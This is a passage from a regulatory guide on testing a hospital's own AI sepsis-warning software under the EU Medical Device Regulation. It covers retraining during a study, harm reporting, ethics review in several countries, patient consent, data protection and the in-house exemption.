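National law can remove the advantage of class IIb. *Avis aux promoteurs*, a French checklist for sponsors, groups class I with non-invasive class IIa devices, and class IIb with class III. A French hospital can therefore expect to wait for an authorisation even if everyone agrees that its tool is class IIb.

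An assessor could still put the sepsis tool in class III, as section 3 explained. The team has to state the class and the rule behind it in its application, and the authority may dispute them. If the hospital starts on 1 February as class IIb and the authority then decides that the tool is class III, the study will have begun without the authorisation it needed. The hospital should ask the authority which class it thinks applies before submitting. If it gets no answer, it should plan around the class III dates.

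Under Article 61, the maker of a class III device may ask an EU expert panel to review its clinical development strategy and its plans for the study. The maker must consider the panel's views but can't rely on them later in certification. In class IIb, only makers of certain devices that give or remove medicines have this option, so the sepsis tool would not qualify in that class.

### Retraining the model during the study

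Two months into the study, the team may notice that the tool misses sepsis in older patients. The team could retrain the model in an afternoon, but it can't start using the new version on the ward the next day.

Article 75 covers changes likely to substantially affect participants' safety, health or rights, or the reliability of the data. The Medical Device Coordination Group says a change to the device is generally a substantial modification. A retrained model will miss different patients and raise different false alarms, so retraining is almost certainly a substantial modification. Changing the warning threshold probably is too, even if the model stays the same.

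The sponsor must notify the authority of the change within a week, which the group counts from the day the sponsor issues the updated documents. The sponsor may introduce the change 38 days after the notification, unless the authority refuses or an ethics committee issues a negative opinion that applies nationwide. The authority can approve the change sooner, or add seven days to consult experts. In some countries, this period is paused while the authority waits for information.

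In the class IIb calendar, suppose the team issues the new documents on 3 May 2027 and notifies the authority on 10 May. The retrained model could be in use from 17 June, or from 24 June if the authority consults experts. The study ends on 28 July, so the model would run for less than six weeks.

The team would then have results from two versions of the model, and possibly too few patients to judge either. It could combine the results only if it could show that the versions were equivalent. If the change means that the study design can no longer provide the intended evidence, the authority may refuse the modification, and the hospital may need a new application. The Medical Device Coordination Group leaves member states to assess this case by case.

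Most teams are better off keeping the model frozen until the study is finished and improving it afterwards. If the tool proves unsafe, the sponsor should pause the study rather than leave the faulty version running for 38 days. A model that learns from each day's patients is least suited to the procedure, because every update could count as a new modification.

A team that expects to retrain can put a small exploratory stage and a larger confirmatory stage in one investigation plan. The group accepts this in some situations but wants sponsors to use it sparingly. The authority may approve the study on condition that the sponsor submits the first-stage results as a substantial modification before starting the second stage. The sepsis team could retrain between the stages and test the final version on new patients.

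The group's examples of changes that may be substantial include many outside the software, such as a new endpoint, a different number of participants, an additional site or investigator, a new insurance policy and a change in investigators' training. Fixing a spelling mistake on the sepsis screen would not normally count as substantial, but countries differ on whether sponsors must report minor changes. The group also advises against submitting a second substantial modification while the first is under assessment.

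### Reporting harm

Article 80 requires the sponsor to record every serious adverse event, such as a death or a life-threatening deterioration. The sponsor must report an event to the authority without delay if the device, the comparator or a study procedure caused it or could reasonably have caused it. The sponsor must also report device deficiencies, meaning faults in the device or errors in using it, that could have led to a serious adverse event in less fortunate circumstances.

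The second duty matters a great deal for software. If the sepsis tool receives no laboratory results for six hours, the hospital may have to report the failure even if no patient was harmed, because a patient with sepsis could have gone unnoticed. A team used to drug trials may overlook this, because reports in those trials mostly begin with a patient who has become ill.

It is harder to judge whether to report a death, because some ward patients will die of sepsis during the study whatever the tool does. Suppose the tool raises no warning, the nurse first notices the illness on the next round and the patient dies. If an earlier warning might have saved the patient, a causal link is reasonably possible and the hospital should report the death, even though the tool didn't cause the infection and was expected to miss some cases. If the team didn't report missed cases because they were expected,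 it would hide the tool's main risk from the authority.

The plan should state who reviews each death, how quickly, and what the reviewers look at. Article 80 requires the reporting period to reflect the severity of the event but sets no fixed number of days. The Medical Device Coordination Group gives more detail in its guidance, MDCG 2020-10/1. The sponsor can send an incomplete report first and the rest later. It also needs an agreement that the investigators will tell it about events promptly, even if the sponsor and investigators work in the same hospital.

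When a CE-marked tool is studied within its intended purpose as part of the maker's follow-up under Article 74(1), the study instead mainly follows the reporting rules for products on the market.

### Ending the study and reporting the results

A study normally ends with the last participant's last visit, unless the plan sets another date. Under Article 77, the sponsor must notify the authority within 15 days that the study has ended and submit a report within a year, whatever the outcome. The report must include any negative findings and come with a summary that the device's intended users can easily understand. If the sponsor needs more than a year for scientific reasons, the plan must say when the results will be ready and justify the delay.

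A sponsor that stops a study early faces shorter deadlines. It must tell the authority within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it stopped for safety reasons, and submit a report within three months. The same deadlines apply to a temporary halt, but the Medical Device Coordination Group does not expect a report if the study restarts within those three months. To restart after a safety halt, the sponsor must notify the authority of a substantial modification. According to Nyåkern, the 2026 edition of ISO 14155 also requires the sponsor to ask participants for consent again.

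Under Article 77, the study report and its summary become public even if the hospital abandons the product, so it can't keep a poor result private that way. They are published when the maker registers the device for sale, before it reaches the market, or a year after the report is submitted if the device is still unregistered. If the study ends early or is temporarily halted, they become public as soon as the sponsor submits them. The hospital can ask for confidential commercial information to be withheld.

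The sponsor must keep the study documents for at least 10 years after the study ends or, if the device is later marketed, at least 10 years after the last device reaches the market. The group counts from the last individual device supplied, not from the product's launch. If the hospital's sepsis tool stays on sale until 2037, the hospital must keep its 2027 records until 2047.

### Studies in several countries

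A sponsor that wants to test its tool in several member states currently applies to each one. Article 78 provides for a single application instead, with one member state coordinating the assessment. Member states can choose whether to take part until May 2027, after which they all must. The procedure is optional for sponsors.

The member states have six days to agree on a coordinator. If they can't agree, the state that the sponsor proposed takes the role. The coordinator checks the application within 10 days, sends the other states a draft assessment within 26 days of validation and completes the final version within 45. Each state then has five days to announce its decision. The process takes up to 66 days, not counting pauses for questions. For class IIb and III devices, the coordinator can add 50 days to consult experts.

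If the coordinator finds the study unacceptable, the finding binds every country involved. If the coordinator finds it acceptable, a country can still refuse on limited grounds, for example because participants would receive worse treatment than is normal in that country. Each country still does its own checks of the sites, investigators, insurance, consent documents and ethics opinion.

For a class III tool, the single procedure is slightly slower on paper than separate applications submitted on the same day, which take 55 days. But the sponsor answers only one set of scientific questions and is less likely to receive conflicting demands.

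The benefit of a single application under Article 78 is less certain for a non-invasive class IIb tool. Article 78 refers back to Article 70, which lets such a study start after validation, but it also describes an assessment and a decision by every country. It is unclear whether the sponsor must wait for them. If it must, the sepsis team could start sooner by submitting separate applications in countries that allow a study to start after validation.

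The procedure also depends on the EUDAMED database. Kapp-Schwoerer and Pisacane report in *Updates on the Medical Device Regulation* that several of its systems have been operational since 27 November 2025, but not the module for clinical investigations. In December 2023, the Medical Device Coordination Group said that no coordinated procedure was available yet and that some member states would test one voluntarily once EUDAMED could handle the applications. The 2027 duty will be hard to carry out as written unless the module is ready in time.

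Until sponsors have to use the module, they submit applications and reports through the channel the national authority specifies. The hospital should confirm the channel shortly before 8 January. The missing module also affects transparency, because Article 77 relies on EUDAMED to make study reports public.

Under the 2025 proposal, the European Medicines Agency would help national authorities coordinate their work on clinical investigations. That could reduce differences between countries, but a sponsor applying in early 2027 can't count on it.

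### Studies that also test a medicine

Suppose the hospital wants to test its sepsis tool together with a new antibiotic, which doctors would start as soon as a warning appears. If the study collects data on both products, the hospital must follow the MDR for the software and the Clinical Trials Regulation, Regulation (EU) No 536/2014, for the antibiotic.

The EU has no joint procedure for studies that test a medicine and a device together. The hospital has to submit two applications through separate systems, and the Medical Device Coordination Group says that each must be complete in itself and can't refer to documents in the other. Much of the content will be the same, so the team must keep both applications consistent whenever something changes. The study can't begin until both sets of rules allow it, so even if a class IIb tool qualifies for a quick start, the study must wait while the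 medicine is under review.

The Commission proposed a solution on the same day as its MDR amendments, in a separate bill, the European Biotech Act (COM(2025) 1022). The Commission says the bill would amend the Clinical Trials Regulation to include a coordinated assessment of studies that combine medicines with devices, diagnostics or both. Because the bill is separate, Parliament and the Council could adopt the MDR changes without changing the rules for combined studies.

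## Ethics review and hospital approvals

The sepsis team needs an ethics committee's opinion and several approvals from its own hospital, as well as authorisation from the competent authority. Article 62(3) of the MDR, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), requires a scientific and ethical review of every clinical investigation. An ethics committee must carry out the ethical review under national law, and at least one lay person must take part. Member states must make the committee's procedure compatible with the competent authority's.

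Member states decide the rest, including who else sits on the committee, what it charges, and whether the sponsor goes to the committee or the authority first. The Medical Device Coordination Group therefore tells sponsors to check national rules and make sure both bodies have the same versions of updated documents.

The MDR lets an ethics committee block a study with a refusal that applies nationwide, but doesn't require the committee's approval. Read literally, the regulation would let a class IIb study start after validation while the committee was still deliberating. Some countries prevent this through national law. In Germany, a study may begin only with both the committee's favourable opinion and the authority's approval, according to BfArM.

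### Why one approval doesn't replace the other

Germany's device act, the *MPDG* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2020), for example, divides the review between the ethics committee and BfArM. Only the committee checks the consent arrangements, privacy, the protection of vulnerable patients, the investigators' qualifications and the suitability of the site. BfArM checks whether the device meets the safety requirements in Annex I. Both weigh the risks against the expected benefits, and both can reject a study whose design can't produce useful evidence.

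The ethics committee may approve the sepsis study even if no one has checked whether the software can confuse two patients with the same surname. BfArM could find the software safe enough to test without judging whether a patient with a fever would understand the consent form.

A hospital can easily get ethics approval for a clinical investigation without having filed it as one. Suppose the team describes its project to the committee as "an evaluation of a ward dashboard". The committee reviews it as ordinary medical research and approves it after finding the data handling acceptable. The team then switches on the dashboard's warnings and measures how soon patients receive antibiotics. This is a clinical investigation of a device without a CE mark, and nobody has notified the competent authority.

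German teams can mistake one kind of ethics committee letter for another because the same committee can issue both. Under the professional rules for doctors, researchers must seek a committee's advice. Under the device act, the sponsor must obtain a formal opinion, which it requests through the national device database, DMIDS. If the team never used DMIDS, its letter is almost certainly not the formal opinion. The University of Oldenburg warns its researchers that the committee's advice "can only ever be cursory" and does not relieve them of their legal responsibilities.

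A sponsor that is unsure whether a clinical trial needs authorisation can ask BfArM for a decision. According to BfArM's *Application for a decision on the authorisation requirement of a clinical trial*, an informal application is enough, and ethics committees can apply too. A committee can therefore ask for a decision if a member suspects that a "dashboard" is a medical device.

The MDR has no procedure for authorising a study after it has taken place. If the authority discovers an unauthorised study while it is running, it can stop the study. After the study ends, the missing authorisation is still likely to come up when the hospital applies for a certificate, because Article 61 requires the clinical evaluation to consider whether earlier investigations followed the MDR's rules.

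### The Netherlands and Germany compared

In the Netherlands, the sponsor of an Article 62 study sends the file to CCMO, the central committee on research involving human subjects, which is also the competent authority. CCMO checks that the study falls under the MDR and that no document is missing. If it misses the deadline for this check, the file counts as validated. CCMO then passes the file to the review committee the sponsor has chosen, which assesses the substance. One committee's review covers all the hospitals in a study.

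The choice of committee depends on the risk class. According to CCMO's *What is assessed by whom?*, any accredited committee can review a non-invasive class IIb device, but only eight named committees and CCMO itself can review a class III device. The sepsis team can't be sure that everyone will accept its software as class IIb, so it should choose one of those nine. Otherwise a dispute about the class could force it to start again with another committee.

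Oddly, a Dutch committee can take longer to review a lower-risk device than a higher-risk one. It has 45 days to decide on a class III device, plus 20 if it consults experts. ECRIN's *Medical Device*, a country guide from a European clinical research network, confirms that this limit covers only class III and invasive class II devices. For the others, CCMO's *Assessment time limits for clinical investigations with medical devices* allows up to two periods of 56 days. If CCMO validated the sepsis file on 18 January 2027, the committee would have until 4 March to decide on a class III tool, but until 10 May on a class IIb tool. The likely reason is that the MDR sets a deadline for authorising the riskier devices but none for the others, which are meant to start soon after validation. A committee may well decide before these limits, but questions to the sponsor stop the clock in both cases.

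In Germany, the sponsor must first apply to the ethics committee responsible for the investigator under state law, and can apply to the authority only after receiving the committee's opinion. The committee has 30 days from receiving a proper application, plus 15 if it consults experts. If the study has several sites, the committees responsible for the other sites check the local investigators and facilities, and send their views to the lead committee within 20 days.

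Germany also excludes class IIb devices from the MDR's faster route. Only class I and non-invasive class IIa devices qualify for a shorter procedure, in which BfArM has 10 days after validation to object that the sponsor chose the wrong class. A class IIb sepsis tool needs full authorisation, as a class III tool does. This takes longer, but a disagreement over whether the tool is class IIb or class III can't lead a German hospital to follow the wrong procedure.

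| | Netherlands | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Order for an Article 62 study | CCMO checks the file, then the committee assesses it | Committee first, then BfArM |
| Choice of committee | Sponsor chooses | State law decides |
| Limit for non-invasive class IIb | 112 days after validation | 30 days for the committee, then 45 days after validation for BfArM |
| Limit for class III | 45 days after validation | Same as class IIb |
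| Fee for a non-commercial sponsor | €3,700 in 2027 | Up to €9,900 for BfArM, plus the committee's fee |
| Article 82 study | Committee approves within 112 days and charges its own fee | Committee approves, then sponsor notifies BfArM, with an exemption for some CE-marked devices |

The Dutch fee for reviewing a study of a device without a CE mark is €3,700. CCMO's *Fees for reviewing research with a medicinal product*, which also covers devices, lists €2,780 for the study and €920 for reviewing the product information. A commercial sponsor pays three times as much, €11,100. A hospital that resubmits its file after a refusal or withdrawal pays half the usual rate.

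German fees are harder to predict. BfArM charges between €2,000 and €9,900 for an application, with no reduction for academic sponsors, according to ECRIN. A German government service page, FIM-Portal's *Klinische Prüfung bei Medizinprodukten Genehmigung* (2022), gives €3,000 as the minimum. ECRIN also lists €600 to €2,000 for a substantial amendment and €100 to €400 for each notification of a serious adverse event. The notification fees could add up in a study of very ill patients. The ethics committee charges separately, and its fees depend on the state and the committee, according to ECRIN's *Medical Device Germany*.

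### Austria, Finland and France

Austria, like Germany, requires the ethics committee's vote before the sponsor applies to the authority. *Clinical investigations with medical devices*, from the Austrian authority BASG, says that the application must contain the committee's final favourable vote. A preliminary vote doesn't count, and the clinical investigation plan, the investigator's brochure and the patient information must match the versions the committee approved. BASG advises against applying to the committee while BASG's procedure is running, because the final vote usually can't arrive within the MDR's deadlines.

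Finland's competent authority, Fimea, also authorises Article 82 studies, and it directs sponsors to a national ethics committee and six regional ones. A Finnish hospital therefore needs Fimea's authorisation even for an academic study, whereas a Dutch hospital running an Article 82 study deals only with an ethics committee.

In France, the national agency authorises the study, and a committee for the protection of persons gives the ethics opinion. A national system assigns the committee at random, so a French sponsor can't choose one that is familiar with machine learning, whereas a Dutch sponsor can try to.

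### Whether a committee can judge software

German law requires at least eight members on a committee that reviews device studies: a lawyer, an ethicist, a specialist in medical technology, three doctors, a statistician and a lay person. None of them has to know anything about machine learning, so the technology specialist may have worked only on implants and the statistician may never have examined a prediction model. Dutch committees must include an expert on medical devices, but they too can lack anyone who knows machine learning.

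The extra 15 days give a German committee time to consult outside experts. The committee can ask the sponsor for more information only once, so the sepsis team should answer the obvious questions in its first application. These include how many sepsis cases the model missed in old records, whether those patients were older or sicker than the others, who chose the warning threshold, and what happens on the ward when the software fails.

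BfArM also wants applicants to describe lower-risk ways of getting the same information. For an AI tool, these would include tests on stored records and silent testing. Applicants have to explain what they could not learn from these tests, such as whether nurses respond to warnings in time.

Ethics committees may become more consistent in how they assess device studies. Germany's Medical Research Act, in force since October 2024, provides for nationwide guidelines on these assessments, according to *Medizinforschungsgesetz (MFG)* (2026), a summary by BIOPRO, a state agency for the health industry. In the Netherlands, CCMO's *Review of a clinical investigation with a medical device* guides committees on the quality and safety of the devices being tested. General device guidance helps less with an AI model whose faults appear only in particular groups of patients.

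### Consent on a hospital ward

Article 63 of the MDR requires a qualified member of the study team to interview the patient before they sign the consent form, give them the information in writing and check that they have understood it. The patient must have enough time to decide. The patient and the interviewer must sign and date the form, and the patient gets a copy. If the patient can't write, an impartial witness signs instead.

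The patient can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, although the sponsor may keep using data it has already collected. For the sepsis tool, the team must therefore be able to switch off the warnings for one patient without switching them off for the whole ward.

Sepsis can cause confusion, so some patients won't be able to consent when the tool matters most. Asking for consent on admission helps, because Article 64, which covers people who lack capacity, applies only to those who neither gave nor refused consent before losing capacity. A patient who consents on admission and later becomes delirious can stay in the study.

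Patients who arrive too confused to consent are harder to enrol. A legal representative must consent for them, and national law determines who that is. The study must also be essential for people who lack capacity, and the team must be unable to get comparable data from patients who can consent. The team can reasonably argue that the study meets these conditions, because confusion can be a sign of sepsis, and excluding confused patients would mean testing the tool on a healthier group than it will be used on.

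Two other conditions in Article 64 fit a warning tool badly. The study must relate directly to a condition "from which the subject suffers", but most patients on the ward will never develop sepsis. The link to sepsis is stronger for a patient with pneumonia, who is at obvious risk, than for one with a broken hip. There must also be scientific grounds for expecting a direct benefit to the patient that outweighs the risks and burdens. Faster treatment would be such a benefit, but only for a patient whose nurse can see the warnings.

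Article 66 allows pregnant or breastfeeding women to take part only if the study could directly benefit them or their child. Article 67 lets member states keep extra rules for prisoners and people in residential care, some of whom will be patients on an adult ward. Article 65 sets separate conditions for minors, which don't apply to a study limited to adults.

Article 68 allows consent after the fact in emergencies, when a sudden, serious condition leaves patients unable to consent and there is no time to reach a representative. The study must be of a kind that researchers can carry out only in emergencies, and it may add only minimal risk and burden. The sepsis tool fits Article 68 poorly because it starts monitoring patients days before any emergency, when the team could ask most of them for consent. A tool that analyses the first blood results of unconscious patients in the emergency department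 would have a much stronger case.

### Randomising whole wards

A team testing a sepsis warning tool might randomise wards rather than patients, switching the tool on in some wards and leaving it off in others. If nurses saw warnings for only half the patients in a room, they would probably become more alert to sepsis in the other half too, and the comparison would understate the tool's effect.

The MDR's consent rules still apply to each patient. If the hospital randomises eight wards and each admits six patients a day, the team would need to hold 48 consent interviews a day. At 20 minutes each, these would take 16 hours of staff time every day, including weekends. Over the study of just under six months planned in section 5, the hospital would collect about 8,500 signed forms, mostly from people who never develop sepsis.

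Individual consent can also weaken the comparison that the design was meant to protect. Patients and staff know which wards have the tool before anyone asks for consent, so if anxious patients agree more readily on the wards with warnings, the groups will differ from the start. A strict reading of Article 64 would keep patients who lack capacity out of the study if their ward has already been assigned to go without the tool, because they can't expect any direct benefit. When researchers randomise individuals, each patient still has a chance of getting the tool at the moment of consent.

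The law on medicines trials has a simpler consent rule for trials that have to assign treatments to groups of patients rather than to individuals. Under Article 30 of the Clinical Trials Regulation, patients count as having consented if they received the information before joining and did not object. A member state can allow this only for a trial that takes place entirely on its own territory. The medicines must already be authorised and must be used as authorised, and patients may receive nothing beyond standard treatment.

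Articles 63 to 68 of the MDR contain no counterpart to the medicines rule. The omission makes little sense for CE-marked software. A hospital may use either of two CE-marked sepsis tools on every patient without a study, but it needs signed consent from thousands of patients to find out which is better. A similar rule for devices would still probably not help the sepsis team, because the medicines rule covers only authorised products and the team's tool has no CE mark.

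The team could randomise wards but show warnings only for patients who have consented. This complies with the MDR and leaves the nurses' usual rounds in place for everyone else. It also reduces the measured effect, because nurses on the same ward would work with the tool for some patients and without it for others. Alternatively, the team could argue that patients on the comparison wards aren't subjects, because they receive ordinary care and the researchers only read their records afterwards. That argument is risky when the investigation plan assigns those wards to the comparison group, so the team should get the authority's view in writing before relying on it.

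### Data protection

The MDR requires sponsors to protect participants' data, but the detailed duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR also applies to studies outside the MDR, including tests on old records.

Consent to take part in the study is separate from the legal ground for processing the patient's data, so a signature under Article 63 does not automatically count as consent under the GDPR. A public hospital may rely instead on its task in the public interest and on national research law. The team needs to know which ground applies before it writes the patient information, because the ground affects what happens to the data when a patient withdraws.

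Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and it names large-scale use of health data as an example. A tool that reads the record of every patient on a ward almost certainly needs an assessment. The hospital must describe how it will use the data and why it needs to, assess the risks to patients, and set out its safeguards.

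For the sepsis tool, the assessment would list each field the software reads, where the calculation runs, who can see the scores and how long the hospital keeps them. If the software runs on a company's cloud service, the hospital needs a data processing contract with that company. The assessment should also cover harms other than data leaks, such as a high sepsis score that stays in the record and could mislead a doctor a year later.

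Under the GDPR, the data protection officer only advises, and the hospital makes the decision and is responsible for it. Many hospitals still treat the officer's signature as permission. If the data protection impact assessment still shows a high risk after all safeguards, the hospital must consult the data protection authority, which has up to eight weeks to respond and can take six more in complex cases.

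The University of Oldenburg says that its ethics committee's advice does not fully cover the data protection impact assessment or the university's register of processing activities. To avoid delays, it recommends contacting the data protection and information security unit at the same time as the committee.

### Other approvals inside the hospital

No EU law lists the internal approvals a hospital must require, and a researcher's first difficulty may be finding the right office. *Research with medical devices*, from the Dutch ethics committee NedMec, refers researchers at the Antoni van Leeuwenhoek hospital to an intranet page, those at the Princess Máxima Center to its trial and data centre, and those at UMC Utrecht to a technical department.

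The IT security office decides whether the software may connect to the live patient record. The office's review can start from the security work the team must do anyway for the manufacturer's statement of conformity.

The head of department and the nursing management have to agree to the extra work. Their agreement matters because Article 62(7) requires facilities that suit the study and resemble those where the device will normally be used, and a ward without enough nurses to respond to warnings is a poor site. In Germany, the staff council may also have a say, because the study will record how quickly individual nurses react, and German law gives staff representatives rights over technical systems that can monitor employees' performance.

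The **hospital's management** signs for the hospital as both sponsor and maker, and arranges the insurance. It should also decide what happens when the study ends, because nurses may have come to rely on the warnings by then, but the permission to test will have lapsed. NFU's *Handvat Klinisch onderzoek* (2021), a guide for Dutch university hospitals, has a chapter on continued use after an investigation.

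If a company developed the tool, the hospital needs a **contract** with it. The contract should specify who the sponsor is, who pays for injuries, who owns the results and whether the hospital may publish unfavourable ones. For AI software, it should also forbid updates during the study without the sponsor's agreement and specify whether the company may use patient data to train later versions. Negotiating these terms can take months, so Germany's Medical Research Act provides for standard contract clauses for device studies, modelled on those for medicines trials. According to BIOPRO, the clauses cover liability, data protection, ownership of results, publication and confidentiality.

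The sepsis team developed its own software, so it has no outside developer to negotiate with. It may still need a contract with the supplier of the patient record system. It may also need one with the university that employs the researchers, if the medical faculty is legally separate from the hospital.

### All the approvals for the sepsis tool in Germany

Suppose the hospital is in Germany and the study takes place only there. The hospital needs the ethics committee's opinion before it can apply to BfArM, so it can't apply to BfArM on 8 January 2027, the date used in the calendar in section 5. It applies to the committee that day and to BfArM on 8 February, once it has the opinion. These dates assume a complete file and no questions.

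| Approval or agreement | Who gives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the wards and nurses' time | Head of department and nursing management | Before 8 January |
| Connection to the live patient record | IT security office | Before 8 January |
| Data protection impact assessment | Hospital management, advised by the data protection officer | Before 8 January |
| Sponsor's application, maker's statement, insurance and contracts | Hospital management | Before 8 January |
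| Recording of nurses' response times | Staff council, where it has a right to decide | Before the first patient joins |
| Favourable ethics opinion | Ethics committee responsible under state law | By 7 February |
| Authorisation of the study | BfArM | By 4 April |
| Informed consent | Each patient or a legal representative | Before the tool is used for that patient |

The ethics committee's time limits come from the 2020 text of the device act. BIOPRO's summary of the later reform mentions only one change to these limits, for studies that involve radiation, so that change shouldn't affect the sepsis tool.

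If the committee and BfArM both consult experts, the authorisation could arrive as late as 9 May. Questions from the committee would add more time, because its review period pauses while the hospital answers. The hospital should get no more than 45 days to answer. If the hospital changes its plan to satisfy BfArM, it must tell the ethics committee at once, and the change counts as approved unless the committee objects within 14 days.

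## AI tools a hospital builds for its own patients

If the study's results are good and the hospital wants the sepsis tool only for its own wards, it can try to qualify for the in-house exemption in Article 5(5) of the MDR, which has several conditions.

Under the exemption, the hospital does not need a CE mark or a notified body, and most of the MDR's other requirements do not apply. This is true for every risk class, so it would matter much less whether the sepsis tool is class IIb or III. The relevant general safety and performance requirements in Annex I still apply, so the hospital must manage the risks and have evidence that the software works. Member states can also restrict particular types of in-house device and inspect the hospitals that make them. Section 9 covers whether such a tool is also high-risk under the AI Act.

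Only a health institution in the EU can use the exemption. MDCG's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (MDCG 2023-1, 2023) describes how national authorities interpret the conditions. A health institution is an organisation whose main purpose is to treat patients or promote public health. A university hospital clearly qualifies, but a university, which mainly teaches and does research, may not. If the university employs the software's developers, the hospital should make sure that the hospital itself controls the code and acts as the maker.

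### The conditions one by one

The hospital may not transfer the device to another legal entity. The definition of a legal entity varies between countries. According to the MDCG, several hospitals on different sites can form a single entity if they belong to one organisation, and one hospital building can house several entities. Staff may use the software remotely, as long as no other entity gets access to it. An app that patients use at home doesn't qualify for the in-house exemption, even if the hospital's own doctors read the data.

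The hospital must make and use the device under an "appropriate" quality management system, meaning written procedures and responsibilities for building, checking, changing and monitoring the device. The MDR doesn't define "appropriate", but the MDCG suggests taking guidance from Article 10(9), which lists what a commercial manufacturer's system must cover. The system can be limited to the departments involved.

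The hospital must justify in its documentation why no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' specific needs at the appropriate level of performance. One MDCG example is a hospital that treats children when the marketed devices are intended only for adults. The hospital should search the market before it starts building and keep monitoring it afterwards. It only has to consider devices that are available in its country and that it can obtain.

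A hospital can't build its own copy of a commercial tool just because the licence is expensive, since the MDCG excludes devices made "purely for economic motives".

The term "equivalent" is difficult to apply to software. The MDCG takes its criteria from the MDR's rules on clinical evaluation, which cover devices' technical, biological and clinical characteristics. Two models trained on different data with different methods could count as technically different, and a hospital could then claim that nothing on the market is equivalent to its own. But the condition is about patients' needs, so a technical difference that doesn't affect care is a poor justification. Running the hospital's tool and a marketed one on the same stored records would provide better evidence.

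**Documentation.** The file must describe the manufacturing facility and process, the design, the performance data and the intended purpose, in enough detail for the authority to check the tool against Annex I. For a software team, the "facility" is presumably the development environment and the servers. The hospital must also make sure it builds the tool as the file describes.

The hospital must publish a declaration that gives its name and address, the details that identify the device, and a statement that the device meets the requirements in Annex I, with reasons for any it does not fully meet. The MDCG's template also has columns for the risk class and the intended purpose. A company that sells a similar product can read the declaration and ask the authority why the hospital didn't buy it instead.

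The hospital must review what it learns from clinical use and correct problems. For an AI tool, that would mean counting missed cases and false alarms, especially after the laboratory changes its equipment or the mix of patients shifts. National law determines whether the hospital must also report incidents to the authority.

A hospital may not make its tool on an industrial scale, a term the MDR doesn't define. The MDCG decides case by case, looking at the volume of production, the commercial aspects and the manufacturing process. It says a laboratory test does not become industrial merely because the laboratory runs it on many samples. By the same reasoning, a model that scores every patient in a large hospital is still one device, so the number of patients alone doesn't make its production industrial.

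The MDR does not require anyone to approve the file in advance, although some countries may want a hospital to notify them when it starts using, changes or withdraws a device. An authority can ask for information at any time. For a new device, the MDCG expects authorities to ask about the design, the safety and performance data, the expected benefit and the lack of a marketed alternative. Once the device is in routine use, they can also ask about its performance, incidents, complaints and corrections.

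In-house status is particularly attractive for AI because a hospital can retrain its model without waiting for a notified body. The MDCG wants hospitals to evaluate and document critical changes, but a hospital may start using the new version on patients before anyone outside has reviewed it.

### When a trial is still a clinical investigation

The MDCG lists in-house devices and investigational devices as separate lawful categories, but a new tool usually has to be an investigational device before it can become an in-house one. The hospital needs performance data before it can declare that its device meets Annex I. Stored records might provide enough data for a low-risk tool. The sepsis tool also needs a test in live care, which is a clinical investigation even if the hospital plans to use the tool only for its own patients.

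Once the tool meets the conditions and is in routine use, counting its errors is part of the required review and doesn't by itself turn ordinary care into a study. If the hospital then draws up a protocol and compares wards with and without the tool, it is again systematically assessing performance, and Article 82 probably applies if the hospital doesn't plan to certify the tool.

It would be risky for a hospital to assume that Article 5(5) exempts its in-house devices from the Regulation's requirements on studies. The text gives some support for reading the exemption from "the requirements of this Regulation" that broadly, but Belgium, for example, has a separate procedure for studies of in-house devices.

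### What hospitals have reported

The most detailed published account comes from OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam. *Applying and validating a quality management system for in-house developed medical software* (Lagerburg, van den Boorn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the hospital put a prediction model through a quality system it had designed for physical products, such as 3D-printed surgical guides. The project team consisted of a data scientist, two doctors, a technical physician and two medical physicists. The model was the data science team's first piece of medical software.

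The quality system had 32 items, 22 of which applied to the model. Most of the others, such as packaging and sterilisation, applied only to physical objects. The data scientists already documented their work using a standard method for data projects, so the team checked how many of the 22 items those documents covered. The documents fully covered 32% of the items, partly covered 23%, and did not cover the remaining 45%.

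The data scientists had a test protocol and a validation report, but no market search, risk analysis, clinical research plan or user training. Other good data science teams may well have the same gaps, because their usual documents cover how they built the model rather than why the hospital needs it or what could go wrong on the ward.

Lagerburg and colleagues conclude that a team with a structured way of working can meet the requirements "without too much effort", but they give no hours or costs, so the effort is hard to judge. OLVG already had a working quality system, medical physicists who knew it, and a patient record system whose supplier provided procedures for maintenance and training. A hospital without these should expect much more work. The team froze its model. It records minor deviations in the code and treats a major one as a new project with a complete new file.

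An outside MDR expert later audited the whole quality system and reviewed the model's file. The auditor thought the file was a good basis but questioned how the team had validated the software and its results, because the team had not used IEC 62304 or EN 82304, two standards for medical software. The team replied that its general quality standard, ISO 13485, contained the same elements, and that its data science method gave comparable guidance. That answer is not entirely convincing, since the team accepts that IEC 62304 gives more guidance on some steps of software development. A hospital starting now would avoid this objection by using IEC 62304 from the beginning.

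The auditor was not a government inspector, and published accounts of an authority inspecting a hospital's own AI tool are hard to find. The MDCG's list of possible questions is the best available guide to what an inspector would ask.

Other accounts give less detail about the regulatory work. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation* presents three AI tools developed in a German hospital setting, each with its own intended purpose and patient group, and outlines possible prospective trials for them.

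In Spain, a team built its own AI to screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye caused by diabetes. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* recommends building a tool in-house only to institutions that have the resources and can't find a suitable commercial product. It warns that the work takes dedicated AI and software teams working closely with clinicians. It also wrongly describes the in-house route as an authorisation from a notified body. Notified bodies have no role under Article 5(5).

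### Four hard cases

MDCG 2023-1 counts modifying an existing device to create a new one as manufacturing. A hospital that buys a CE-marked sepsis model and retrains it on its own patients' data therefore becomes the maker of the retrained version and can try to use the in-house exemption. But the vendor's original is the obvious candidate for an equivalent device on the market, so the hospital has to show that the original performs too poorly on its patients and that retraining fixes this. It also has to show that the whole product meets Annex I, which may be impossible if the vendor won't disclose how it built the model.

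It is less clear whether the exemption applies if the vendor does the retraining. *Core Legal Challenges for Medical 3D Printing in the EU* leaves open whether a hospital can use outside consultants or production services, or buy in a design, and still claim the exemption. The same questions apply to AI. Hiring a contract programmer who works under the hospital's direction seems defensible. A vendor that retrains the same model for ten hospitals and hosts all the versions looks like a company selling a device.

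Five hospitals that are separate legal entities can't currently share an in-house model, even if they paid for it together. Giving the other four a login to a server at the first hospital isn't allowed either, because that makes the device available to them.

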